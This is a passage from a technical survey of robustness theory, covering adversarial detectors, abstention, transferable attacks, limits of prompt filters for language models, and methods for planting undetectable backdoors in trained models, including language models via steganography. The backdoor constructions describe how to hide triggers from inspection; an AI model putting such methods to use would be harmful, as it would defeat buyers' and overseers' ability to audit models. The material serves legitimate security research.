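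Given an altered image $\hat x$, the new classifier first runs the detector and copies its label if there is one. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and copies that label instead. If $\hat x$ came from a natural image $x$ at most $\varepsilon/2$ away, the search will succeed, because $x$ itself qualifies. It may find some other image $x'$, but then

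$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon .$$

The detector is robust on $x$, so it must either reject $x'$ or label it correctly. Since it accepted $x'$, the label is correct.

The converse also holds. We can turn a classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector that rejects any image within $\varepsilon/2$ of one the classifier labels differently. If an attacker moves $x$ by $\varepsilon$ and obtains a wrong label, the classifier still labels the image halfway between the two correctly, so the detector rejects the altered image.

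Tramèr used the theorem to check whether the results claimed for 14 published detectors were plausible. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers had built. One detector reportedly withstood changes of size 2.9 on 75 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. That would imply a classifier that withstands changes of size 1.45 on 75 percent of the images, but the best known classifier did so on only 30 percent. Another detector supposedly withstood changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not against an attacker who knew about the detector, and stronger attacks later broke a number of the detectors.

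Detectors whose robustness has been mathematically proven fit the theorem well. The best provably robust classifier handled 39 percent of CIFAR-10 images at one distance, and the best provably robust detector handled 37 percent at twice that distance.

The theorem transfers some limits from classifiers to detectors but not others. If robust classification needs a certain amount of training data however much computation is available, so does robust detection. Computational hardness doesn't transfer, because the classifier in the proof may be impractically slow. It has to search near an image for another that a neural network accepts, which is an intractable optimisation problem. Theorists have constructed tasks for which no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. An efficient detector for such a task would imply only that a slow robust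 classifier exists, which is consistent with the hardness result.

The conclusion about the 12 detectors therefore depends on the further assumption that slow classifiers would not be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr supports this assumption with evidence that robustness seems to be limited by data, since existing methods already reach 100 percent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and fall short only on new ones. This evidence makes the assumption reasonable for photographs but does not prove it.

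### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

Real attackers also make large changes to inputs. Spammers, for example, get explicit images past filters by covering part of the picture with a large coloured rectangle. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the attacker to submit any inputs, with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the model. To offset this, the model receives the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before choosing which to answer, and it may abstain on the rest.

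The defence requires a model that can abstain and that sees many unlabelled inputs together. A model that cannot abstain has to label even inputs unlike anything in its training data. If it sees only one input at a time, an attacker who finds a single ordinary-looking input that it gets wrong can submit that input a thousand times. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the unlabelled inputs are necessary.

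Suppose a learner has to find an interval on the number line, where numbers inside the interval are labeled positive and the rest negative. If the training data include a positive example with negative examples on both sides, each boundary lies in a gap between a positive and a negative example. The learner can abstain in those two gaps and make no errors elsewhere. If all the training examples are negative, the interval could be in any gap between them. The learner then abstains in every gap that contains more than $k$ test inputs and answers "negative" everywhere else. Since the true interval fits inside one gap, the learner makes at most $k$ errors.

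Goldwasser and colleagues' general algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a function $h$ on the labelled examples. It then looks for a second function that agrees with $h$ on all the training data but disagrees on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test batch, and abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats this until it finds no such function, which takes at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

The model makes few errors because the true function is a possible rival to $h$. The true function agrees with $h$ on the training data, so the algorithm would not have stopped if $h$ were wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs the model still answers. The model also rarely abstains on natural inputs, because it never abstains on a training example and its rule for abstaining is too simple to treat new examples from the same source very differently.

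With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, the error rate on the batch and the abstention rate on natural inputs are both at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the functions under consideration can label in every possible way. Intervals have $d=2$, so a million examples of each kind bring both rates below 1 percent. For a class with a VC dimension of one billion, it would take about nine trillion examples of each kind to bring the bound down to 10 percent. The guarantee limits abstention only on natural inputs, so if the attacker supplies the entire batch, the model may refuse to answer any of it.

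Computation is another obstacle, because Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the function with the fewest errors on any labelled data, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes of functions. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that any efficient method for rejecting only whole batches, which seems easier, can be turned into an efficient method for rejecting individual inputs.

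By the earlier swapping argument, a learner that can tell $m$ test inputs from $m$ training inputs can classify a single input as test or training about $1/m$ better than chance. The conversion strengthens this weak test by splitting the inputs into regions. It stops splitting a region when the learner accepts the test inputs there or when nearly all the inputs there come from one source.

Both kinds of rejection are therefore hard for halfspaces, functions that separate positive from negative points with a flat boundary. An efficient method that worked for every training distribution would also solve a long-standing open problem about learning logical formulas. Earlier work avoided this difficulty by assuming well-behaved training data, such as data from a Gaussian distribution. Klivans and colleagues instead showed that an efficient algorithm exists for halfspaces if the learner can request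 the labels of points it chooses before it sees the test batch.

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a learner that has no clean training data and sees $T$ inputs one at a time, some natural and some inserted by an attacker. The learner can answer or abstain, and it sees the correct label after each answer. Every wrong answer counts as an error, and so does every abstention on a natural input. If the learner knows the source of the natural inputs, its errors grow only like $\log T$ for a class of fixed VC dimension. If it doesn't, they can be of order $\sqrt T$ even when the VC dimension is 1. For a million inputs, ignoring constants, this means roughly 1,000 errors instead of 14.

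The worst-case stream consists of about $\sqrt T$ blocks, each from a different source. One block, chosen at random, is natural, and the attacker supplies the rest. Nothing in the stream depends on which block is natural, so abstaining has about a $1/\sqrt T$ chance of being a mistake. The construction also sets the labels so that guessing is wrong about as often, and so that mistakes in one block don't help with the next. More computation would not help this learner, because it lacks a reference distribution.

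### Attacks that fool every defender

For complex tasks, a single attack may defeat every defence that stays within a given computing limit. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, call this a transferable attack and define it through a game. The attacker and the defender can both draw labelled examples of a task. The attacker then sends a batch of inputs without seeing the defender's model, and the defender answers them and judges whether the batch is natural. The attack succeeds if every defender within the computing limit gets many answers wrong and none can reliably tell the batch from a natural one.

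An attacker can easily fool the defender or avoid suspicion if it doesn't have to do both. If the task is to count the prime factors of three-digit numbers, the attacker can fool everyone by sending 600-digit numbers, but the defender will spot them immediately. If the attacker forwards natural inputs instead, nobody will find them suspicious, but the defender will answer most of them correctly.

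It is hard for an attack to both cause errors and escape detection, because the defender can always train an ordinary model. Suppose this model errs on 1 percent of natural inputs and the attack makes it err on 10 percent. Then the attacker's source and the natural source are at least 0.09 apart in total variation distance, yet no defender within the budget can detect the difference. Głuch and colleagues proved that every transferable attack yields a pair of sources that are far apart but computationally indistinguishable within the given budgets. The existence of such a pair is closely related to the existence of one-way functions, but not equivalent, because producing samples from the pair may require access to examples of the task.

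In an adversarial defence, the defender goes first and publishes a trained model. The attacker studies the model before choosing a batch of inputs. The defence works if the defender rarely flags natural batches and the model answers most of the attacker's batch correctly whenever the defender doesn't flag it.

For example, suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and every number above an unknown threshold is labelled positive. If the labelled examples show that the threshold is between 0.495 and 0.505, the defender can flag everything in that gap. No attacker, however powerful, can cause an error anywhere else, and only 1 percent of natural inputs fall in the gap. Głuch and colleagues proved that similar defences exist for every task with a modest VC dimension, so these tasks have no transferable attack.

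If no transferable attack exists, then for each attack some defender could withstand it, but it may be a different defender each time. A defence requires one defender that withstands every attack, so the absence of a transferable attack doesn't immediately imply that a defence exists.

Głuch and colleagues proved that every learnable classification task has at least one of three things: a transferable attack, an adversarial defence or a watermark. A watermark is in effect a backdoor that the owner of a model plants so they can prove that someone has copied it. The owner trains an accurate model and creates natural-looking inputs. Anyone who relies on a copy will err on these inputs, but someone with enough computing power to train a new model can do well on them. The researchers suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a defender facing an attacker with budget $T$ needs about $T^2$ to build a defence,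 if one exists.

An attacker can sometimes win with less computing power than the defender. In one example, the inputs are points on a circle, a line through the centre separates the two classes, and half the inputs arrive encrypted. The encryption scheme allows anyone to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The attacker learns roughly where the line is, picks a point very close to it and sends it encrypted. A defender with more computing power may know the line well enough to misclassify only 0.1 percent of natural inputs, but it misclassifies about 10 percent of the attacker's encrypted points if they come from the 1 percent closest to the line. The attacker sends encrypted points only half the time, to match the natural mixture, so the overall error rate is about 5 percent. The defender can't tell that the encrypted points are unusually close to the line.

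### A quadratic gap in computing power

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, removed the watermark from the list. The 2026 version of their paper proves that, for any budget $S$, every classification task that a learner can master with a budget of about $\sqrt S$ has at least one of the following:

- a transferable attack that costs about $S$ and fools every defender with a budget below about $\sqrt S$
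- a defence that costs about $S$ and withstands every attacker with a budget below about $\sqrt S$.

The proof sets up a game in which one player picks a small attack and the other picks a small defender. The defender's score is the probability that it answers correctly plus its advantage at distinguishing the attack from natural inputs. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, either some random mixture of attacks keeps the score low against every small defender, or some random mixture of defenders keeps it high against every small attack.

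The best mixture might combine an enormous number of programs, but Richard Lipton and Neal Young showed that a mixture of relatively few is nearly as good. Here about $\sqrt S$ programs are enough, and each needs about $\sqrt S$ computation, so the whole mixture needs about $S$, which explains the quadratic gap.

If the attacker wins the game, its mixture is already a transferable attack. If the defender wins, it publishes an ordinary trained model $f$ and uses its mixture as a private checker. The defender secretly tosses a coin to decide whether the checker flags inputs that the mixture marks as suspicious or inputs on which the mixture and $f$ disagree. Each input in a classification task has exactly one correct label, so when the two disagree, at least one is wrong.

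The guarantees are fairly weak. For a task that a learner can master with 1 percent error, Gluch and colleagues get either an attack or a defence with these properties:

| | Errors on the attacker's inputs | Difference in flag rate from natural inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transferable attack | at least 10% for every small defender | below 1 percentage point |
| Adversarial defence | below 25%, unless the flag rate differs | at least 0.005 percentage points |

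By the rule of thumb for biased coins, noticing a difference of 0.005 percentage points could take hundreds of millions of inputs. This is still an improvement on the three-way theorem, because the same kind of attack derived from that theorem could change the flag rate by up to 80 percentage points, and a change that large would be easy to notice.

A quadratic gap is also very large in practice. If a task has no defence, the theorem guarantees an attack on every defender with $10^{20}$ operations only when the attacker has about $10^{40}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. It doesn't establish who wins when the two sides have similar amounts of compute. Gluch and colleagues consider the result good news either way, since a defender can either build a defence or stop trying. But the theorem doesn't determine which of these applies to a particular task, and finding out by solving the game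 would mean comparing exponentially many programs.

### Hiding the right answer with encryption

Gluch and colleagues also construct a classification task with a much stronger transferable attack, using only public-key encryption. Each natural input contains a public key, a visible bit and an encryption of the same bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so a model can learn the task perfectly by copying the visible bit.

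The attacker chooses the two bits independently, so they differ half the time. A defender who could tell when they differ would learn something about the encrypted bit, which the encryption is supposed to prevent. For the same reason, no efficient defender can guess the correct label with probability noticeably above one half. The attacker knows the label because it encrypted the bit. Half of the attacker's inputs could never occur naturally, so the total variation distance between the two sources is 1/2. No polynomial-time defender can detect this difference, even with far more computing power than the attacker.

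A similar trick makes any two-class task vulnerable. The construction attaches an encryption of 0 to each natural input and defines the correct label as the original label, reversed if the encrypted bit is 1. Natural inputs keep their original labels, so a model that ignores the attachment does as well on them as before. The attacker replaces the encryption of 0 with an encryption of a random bit. Every efficient defender is then wrong about half the time and cannot tell which inputs the attacker altered.

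### Computing after the input arrives

The proof of the two-way theorem requires each input to have a single correct answer. In a generative task, such as writing a program, two different answers can both be right, so disagreement between the checker and the model is no longer evidence of an error. Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that, under strong cryptographic assumptions, has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the stronger side has slightly less than a quadratic advantage.

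The task is based on a long computation whose steps must be done in order. An input at level $\ell$ contains the state of the computation after $\ell$ steps, with a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer is a state at least $\sqrt\ell$ steps later, with the same kind of proof. Natural inputs are nearly always at very low levels, and half of them are encrypted, which hides their level.

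A defender can train a model by running the computation for as long as the budget allows and storing some of the states. The model then answers nearly all natural inputs correctly. But an attacker can give the model an easy input, feed the answer back in as the next input and repeat. Each valid answer to an input at level $\ell$ is at least $\sqrt\ell$ steps further ahead, so it takes only about 2,000 rounds to pass level one million. Eventually the model reaches the end of what the defender computed and gives an invalid answer. The attacker then encrypts the input that caused the failure and sends it, so the defender can't see that its level is unusually high.

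A defender able to compute after receiving the input can easily respond by continuing the computation from the state the input contains. The attacker could not have reached a level far beyond the combined work of training and attack, so the defender needs only about the square root of the number of training steps. If training took $10^{12}$ steps, that is roughly a million steps per input, ignoring overheads. The encryption scheme lets the defender continue the computation without decrypting the input. Gluch and colleagues call this an active defence. It also rules out a transferable attack, because the response doesn't rely on anything from training.

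A similar result has been proved for data, using a task in which the active defender draws fresh examples after seeing the input. In classification, extra computation after the input arrives gives no comparable benefit, because the defender can put that computation in the private checker and flag any disagreement with the published model. Nobody yet knows whether the two-way theorem holds for generative tasks at a quadratic gap, or whether it fails for some classification task at a smaller gap.

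These results give some theoretical support to experiments in which reasoning models became harder to fool when they spent more computation on each input. Gluch and colleagues cite several such experiments, along with exceptions, such as attacks that make a model reason less. But the theory doesn't closely match the practice. The active defence in the proof doesn't use the trained model and instead runs a separate, certified computation, whereas a reasoning model uses its training throughout. The comparison also limits how long the published model can run on each input. Without that limit, the defender could publish the longer computation as the model.

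### How contrived the hard tasks are

The public-key tasks are an example of how artificial these constructions can be. An attachment that no efficient model can read reverses the correct label of an otherwise unchanged photograph, only because the task is defined that way. People who label photographs would ignore the attachment, as would a sensible model. For such an attack to work in practice, the right answer would have to depend on something in the input that the defender cannot feasibly compute. Software comes closer to meeting this condition than photographs do, because it can be very hard to predict what a program will do without running it.

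Similar limits apply to separate filters that screen a language model's inputs. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that if there are puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, some language models have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. They acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but argue that in cryptography, weaknesses that looked artificial have often led to real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw that had once seemed a theoretical edge case.

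The comparison supports taking the theorem seriously, but the money was stolen from contracts that already had the flaw, whereas the theorem establishes only that some language models cannot be protected by a faster filter. Someone would still have to show that a particular deployed model is one of them. The theorem does refute any claim that a fast filter works for every model.

The positive results are idealised too. The guarantees for abstaining models require a VC dimension that is small compared with the amount of data, and large neural networks are far too flexible for that. The negative results don't cover these networks either, because nobody has shown that ordinary photographs or text can hide an attack as well as encryption does.

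## Undetectable backdoors in trained models

A bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest consultancy has to judge the model itself by comparing it with models that honest training produces. Until 2022, research on backdoor detection dealt with particular attacks and particular tests. Attackers slipped doctored examples into the training data, researchers found traces of them in the trained network, and attackers then devised methods that suppressed those traces. Cryptographers then asked whether an attacker could defeat every efficient test at once.

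### Defining a backdoor

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. One trains a model $\tilde h$, which answers $+1$ or $-1$, and also outputs a secret key. The other uses the key to turn an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer:

$$\|x-x'\|\le\gamma,\qquad \tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x),$$

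where $\gamma$ limits the size of the change. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to an honest training procedure if, whatever the data, the models from the two procedures are computationally indistinguishable. The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on whether the distinguisher can read the weights.

Either kind of undetectability means that the backdoored model is about as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise an efficient test could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. But the significance of undetectability depends on which honest procedure produces the models used for comparison. A backdoor may be undetectable among models with random weights, or among deliberately scrambled ones, and still be easy to detect among the models people normally use.

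Goldwasser and colleagues define a further property, non-replicability, which protects the owner's exclusive use of the backdoor. A backdoor is non-replicable if someone who has seen many inputs before and after activation is no better at fooling the model than someone who has seen only the model.

### Signatures as keys

The simplest backdoor is triggered by a secret checksum. The model computes $n$ yes-or-no properties of the input, each from its own group of coordinates, and the backdoor controls the output if they all match a secret string of $n$ bits. An input chosen without knowledge of the string matches with probability $2^{-n}$, while the owner can make any input match by changing at most one coordinate in each group. Anyone who reads the model's code can find the string and use it.

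Goldwasser and colleagues replace the checksum with a digital signature. In a signature scheme, the owner of a private key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but not forge one. The backdoored model contains only the public key. It checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part, and behaves like the original model unless it is.

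A black-box tester can find a difference between the backdoored model and the original only by submitting an input with a valid signature, which would require forging one. Signature schemes exist if one-way functions do, and one-way functions exist in both Minicrypt and Cryptomania, so in either world any training procedure can be given a backdoor that black-box tests cannot detect.

With white-box access, the bank could probably spot the signature check, which the construction doesn't disguise, and so know that the model is rigged. It still couldn't find any input on which the backdoored and original models disagree, so it couldn't show a wrongly approved application.

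The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing activated inputs doesn't help an attacker fool the model in ways they couldn't have found without the owner. An attacker could put their own public key into a copy of the model, sign as many inputs as they liked, and learn just as much from those. Any attack they found this way would also work on the original model, because an attack that doesn't forge a signature doesn't depend on the key.

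The construction limits what anyone can certify by querying a model. If an honest training procedure produced models with no adversarial examples, the backdoored version would still have one near every input, and no efficient black-box test could tell the two models apart.

### Tampering with the random numbers

A backdoor has to be hidden in the weights to survive white-box inspection. Goldwasser and colleagues start from training methods that choose some weights at random and never adjust them. A dishonest trainer draws those weights from a planted distribution but otherwise follows the method exactly.

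One such method, random Fourier features, uses a network with a single hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Each hidden unit has a random offset $b_i$ and a list of weights $g_i$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The expression $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in $g_i$ and $x$. Training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$.

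The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is almost exactly half an odd number, such as 0.5 or $-2.5$. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign, so the whole sum changes sign whatever output weights training produced.

Vectors drawn this way lie in thin parallel layers, so the distribution is nicknamed Gaussian pancakes. Distinguishing them from ordinary normal vectors without knowing $s$ is a continuous version of learning with errors. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues proved that this problem is hard if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case for quantum computers. That assumption concerns arbitrary lattices, so Anthropic's 2026 quantum attack, which exploits structured ones, doesn't affect it.

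The rest of the proof uses the fact that anyone can complete the training from a batch of vectors, producing an honest model if the vectors are normal and a backdoored one if they are layered. An efficient test that could distinguish the models could therefore distinguish the vectors too. The consultancy could prove to the bank that it ran the agreed algorithm on the bank's own data and still deliver a backdoored model if nobody checked the random numbers. However, anyone who sees one input before and after activation can recover the key $s$ by subtracting one from the other.

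Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same approach to a layer of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The model averages the outputs of many ReLUs with random weights and answers "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold. The dishonest trainer gives the weights extra variance along a secret sparse direction, a change that is hard to detect if sparse PCA is hard. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input makes the numbers entering the ReLUs more variable. The positive numbers get larger while the negative ones still become zero, so the average rises past the threshold. This backdoor can turn a "no" into a "yes" but not the reverse.

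### What the key is worth

A backdoor can be undetectable without giving the key's owner any real power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, measure that power with backdoor strength, which compares the adversarial examples the owner can make with the best that an efficient outsider can find. A strength above 1 means the owner has an advantage.

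By this measure the Fourier-feature backdoor fails. Bogdanov and colleagues state that its strength is less than 1, so an outsider can efficiently make better adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn and don't give the argument, but a calculation makes it plausible. If someone moves an input by a vector $\delta$, the correlation between a hidden unit's old and new outputs is

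$$e^{-2\pi^2\|\delta\|^2}.$$

For a move of length 1, that is about $3\times10^{-9}$. The hidden units then respond as if to an unrelated input, so the model's answer should flip roughly half the time. An outsider can try a few random moves until one works, changing no more coordinates than the key does. The secret vector $s$ has length at least 2, and its length grows with the number of coordinates.

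Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their backdoor needs a far smaller change than natural adversarial examples do, about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for an input with $d$ coordinates instead of $\sqrt d$. But the $\sqrt d$ comes from general results about classifiers, and these networks are much more fragile. The theorem still holds, so no efficient test can find the planted structure unless the lattice assumption is false. However, honestly trained models of this type are already so easy to fool that the backdoor's owner gains little except convenience. The same change works on nearly every input, and the owner doesn't have to query the model.

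The ReLU backdoor has a similar weakness, at least in the simple form that Goldwasser and colleagues sketch without trying to optimise it. For inputs of length 1, the average ReLU output is about 0.40. Suppose the trainer has doubled the variance along the secret direction. An owner who adds a vector of length 2 in that direction raises the average to about 1.20, but so does an outsider who multiplies the input by three, which moves the input the same distance. The owner has an advantage if the change is limited to a few coordinates, because an outsider who adds an arbitrary sparse vector of length 2 raises the average to only about 0.89.

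### Obfuscated models

Kalavasis and colleagues make the whole model unreadable, which gives them a backdoor that is non-replicable and stays hidden under white-box inspection. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program without changing what it does. If two programs have the same length and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

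Obfuscation alone isn't enough to hide a backdoor, because an honest model and a backdoored one give different outputs on activated inputs. Cryptographers can solve this with a pseudorandom generator. They add a lock to the model that opens only if the generator turns part of the input into a fixed target string twice as long as the seed. If the target is random, almost certainly no seed produces it, so the lock can never open and the locked model does exactly what the honest one does. Obfuscation then makes the two indistinguishable. A dishonest trainer can instead generate the target from a secret seed, so that an input containing the seed opens the lock. Since no efficient test can tell the generator's output from a random string, none can tell the two locked models apart either.

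Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in the output of any training procedure that ends with obfuscation. They extend the method to language models. Text, unlike numerical inputs, has no insignificant digits to adjust, so they also assume a steganographic function, which can hide a message in ordinary-looking text.

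The main limitation is the reference distribution, which requires honest trainers to obfuscate their models too. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have reason to do so, to protect trade secrets and private training data. But a buyer who rejects every obfuscated model avoids this backdoor without having to detect it. Known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are also far too slow for practical use, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

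### Pre-trained image classifiers

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) plant backdoors in image classifiers like those people download from public repositories, whose weights are neither purely random nor obfuscated. They alter the fully connected layers at the end of the network, which turn its internal description of an image into a choice of class, by adding random noise and a component in a secret sparse direction to some of the weights. A faint pattern that changes each pixel of an image by at most 9 percent of its range produces a signal in that direction. The altered layers pass this signal on, so the model outputs the attacker's chosen class.

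The security proof is a reduction from sparse PCA. Adding samples from a sparse PCA problem to the original weights produces a backdoored model if the samples contain a planted signal, and a harmless noisy model if they don't. An efficient test that could tell these models apart would therefore solve sparse PCA in a range where researchers believe it is infeasible. For a network with several altered layers, the proof replaces one layer at a time and adds up the test's advantage from each step.

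Choudhary and colleagues tested three kinds of network on three image datasets: CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Images | Network | Original accuracy (%) | Backdoored accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
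| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | Small convolutional | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | Small convolutional | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

The attack works best on CIFAR-10, where it succeeds on 93.5 to 99.6 percent of images. On traffic signs, the results vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points. Choudhary and colleagues summarise the loss of accuracy as 1.5 to 8.5 points, but across the nine configurations it ranges from 0.2 to 9.1. Some of the attack's success does not come from the altered weights, since the same pattern sent 28.6 percent of SVHN images to the target class in the clean version of the small convolutional network.

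Three detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, had an average advantage of only 0.12 at distinguishing the backdoored models from noisy ones. All three look for a trigger that works suspiciously well. Their failure shows that the attack evades today's standard tools. The broader claim that every efficient detector must fail depends on the theorem.

The theorem's reference distribution is the original model with added noise, which ordinary training doesn't produce. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy model classifies images just as the original does, so any sound detector must not flag it, and therefore can't reliably flag the backdoored model either. Their proof that the noisy and original models agree covers only inputs that the original classifies by a sufficient margin. In practice, the two agreed on 97.2 to 99.97 percent of images, depending on the configuration.

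More importantly, a detector is sound under this argument only if it classifies models by their behaviour. A cautious buyer might prefer a test that rejects any model whose weights seem to have had noise added. The theorem doesn't rule out such a test, because the test would flag harmless noisy models as well as backdoored ones. Nor does the theorem rule out comparing the model's weights with the originals, if the buyer can get them.

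At the sizes tested, even the backdoored and noisy models can be easy to tell apart. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the noisy models averaged 86.8 percent accuracy (standard deviation 0.6 points between runs), and the backdoored ones averaged 78.3 percent (standard deviation 4.3). If these scores are roughly normally distributed, a test that flags every model below 85 percent has an advantage of about 0.9. The buyer would need to know what accuracy to expect, and the test would be much less useful for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, whose accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

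This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows only that the advantage of any efficient test tends to zero as the layers grow. The theorem gives no rate, because the planted clique conjecture it relies on gives none. So nobody can use the theorem to work out how well a backdoor is hidden in a layer of a few hundred units.

Attack success doesn't measure a backdoor's strength. The backdoor's owner has the convenience of a single pattern that works on most images, but outsiders with access to the weights can usually fool an undefended image classifier too, by tailoring a smaller change to each image.

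### Backdoors that honest models already contain

Bogdanov and colleagues construct backdoored models that are close to honest ones in total variation distance, so that even a detector with unlimited computing time can do little better than guess. Their theorem applies to deep networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the $n$ input numbers by a random table of normally distributed weights to produce a smaller number $m$ of outputs, and training never changes this table.
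- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so they cannot move nearby points far apart or bring distant points close together.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

The key is a list $z$ of $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, that the first layer sends almost exactly to zero. Adding $z$ to an input changes every entry but hardly affects the first layer's output, and the later layers can't magnify the difference. Multiples of $z$ also work, so the change can be large. The owner can make two clearly different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. With ordinary adversarial examples, by contrast, the model gives different answers to inputs that look the same. In one demonstration, the model placed a picture of a boot much closer to a visibly altered copy than to another picture of a boot.

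Honestly trained models contain such keys too. There are $2^n$ candidates for $z$, and the chance that a particular one makes all $m$ outputs smaller than a fraction $\kappa$ of their usual size is roughly $\kappa^m$, so some candidate should succeed if $\kappa$ is above about $2^{-n/m}$. The dishonest trainer chooses $z$ first and then draws a random table that nearly cancels it, much as the setter of a lattice problem builds a table around a chosen solution. This method is more likely to produce tables with more keys, but the number of keys varies so little between tables that the distributions of honest and dishonest tables almost coincide.

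The theorem gives a bound on detection and a bound on strength:

$$d_{TV}=\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac mn}\right),\qquad \text{strength}\ge\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{2^{n/m}}{\beta\sqrt{nm}}\right),$$

where $\beta$ measures how much the later layers distort distances, and the tildes hide minor factors. Strength here is the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve with two distinct inputs, divided by the largest that the owner ever gets by adding $z$. The bound on detection needs no unproved assumption. The bound on strength assumes that worst-case lattice problems are hard. As with the lattice tables, the backdoor would stay hidden even if P equalled NP, but it would no longer be worth planting.

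Both bounds improve as the compression ratio $n/m$ grows. If the first layer reduces 10,000 numbers to 100, the strength is around $10^{27}$ before dividing by $\beta$, ignoring minor factors. But the model then has to work from a much smaller summary of its input. At a fixed ratio, the owner can increase the strength only by making $z$ cancel more exactly than any natural key would, which leaves statistical evidence.

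Bogdanov and colleagues give a fast test that detects the small amount of evidence that remains in any case. Forcing the table to cancel $z$ slightly reduces the sum of its squared entries. In the example, the sum is normally about 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of 1,414, and planting the backdoor lowers it by about 100. The test's advantage is therefore about 0.03, and no other test can do much better, even with unlimited computation. But this advantage isn't negligible, and it grows with the number of models examined. Given 800 independently trained models, either all clean or all backdoored, an inspector could tell which with an advantage of about 0.68.

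The three constraints exclude most networks in use. Practitioners usually train the first layer along with the rest, and an ordinary classifier breaks the second constraint when it reduces hundreds of numbers to ten class scores. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore built their demonstration around an embedding model, which turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison. Its first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, a ratio of about 3, so $2^{n/m}$ is about 8. The theorem's bound on strength is then far below 1 if we ignore the hidden factors. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works, but at this size the theorem doesn't guarantee the owner any advantage.

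In separate experiments on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, Bogdanov and colleagues used three search algorithms to look for rival keys. The planted key produced an output of length about $2\times10^{-10}$ to $3\times10^{-10}$, while the best rivals produced outputs of length 0.03 to 0.13, hundreds of millions of times longer. The ratio of inputs to outputs was between 3 and 10, too low for honest tables to contain keys as good as the planted one, so a detector with unlimited time could find the planted key and recognise it as unnatural. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient detectors would still fail, but they haven't proved it.

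The trainer can also use the same secret key $z$ honestly, by revealing it to prove that they trained the model, since nobody else could have found a key that good.

The last column of the table gives what is known about the owner's power compared with that of an efficient outsider.

| Backdoor | Detector's access | Assumption | Networks covered | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
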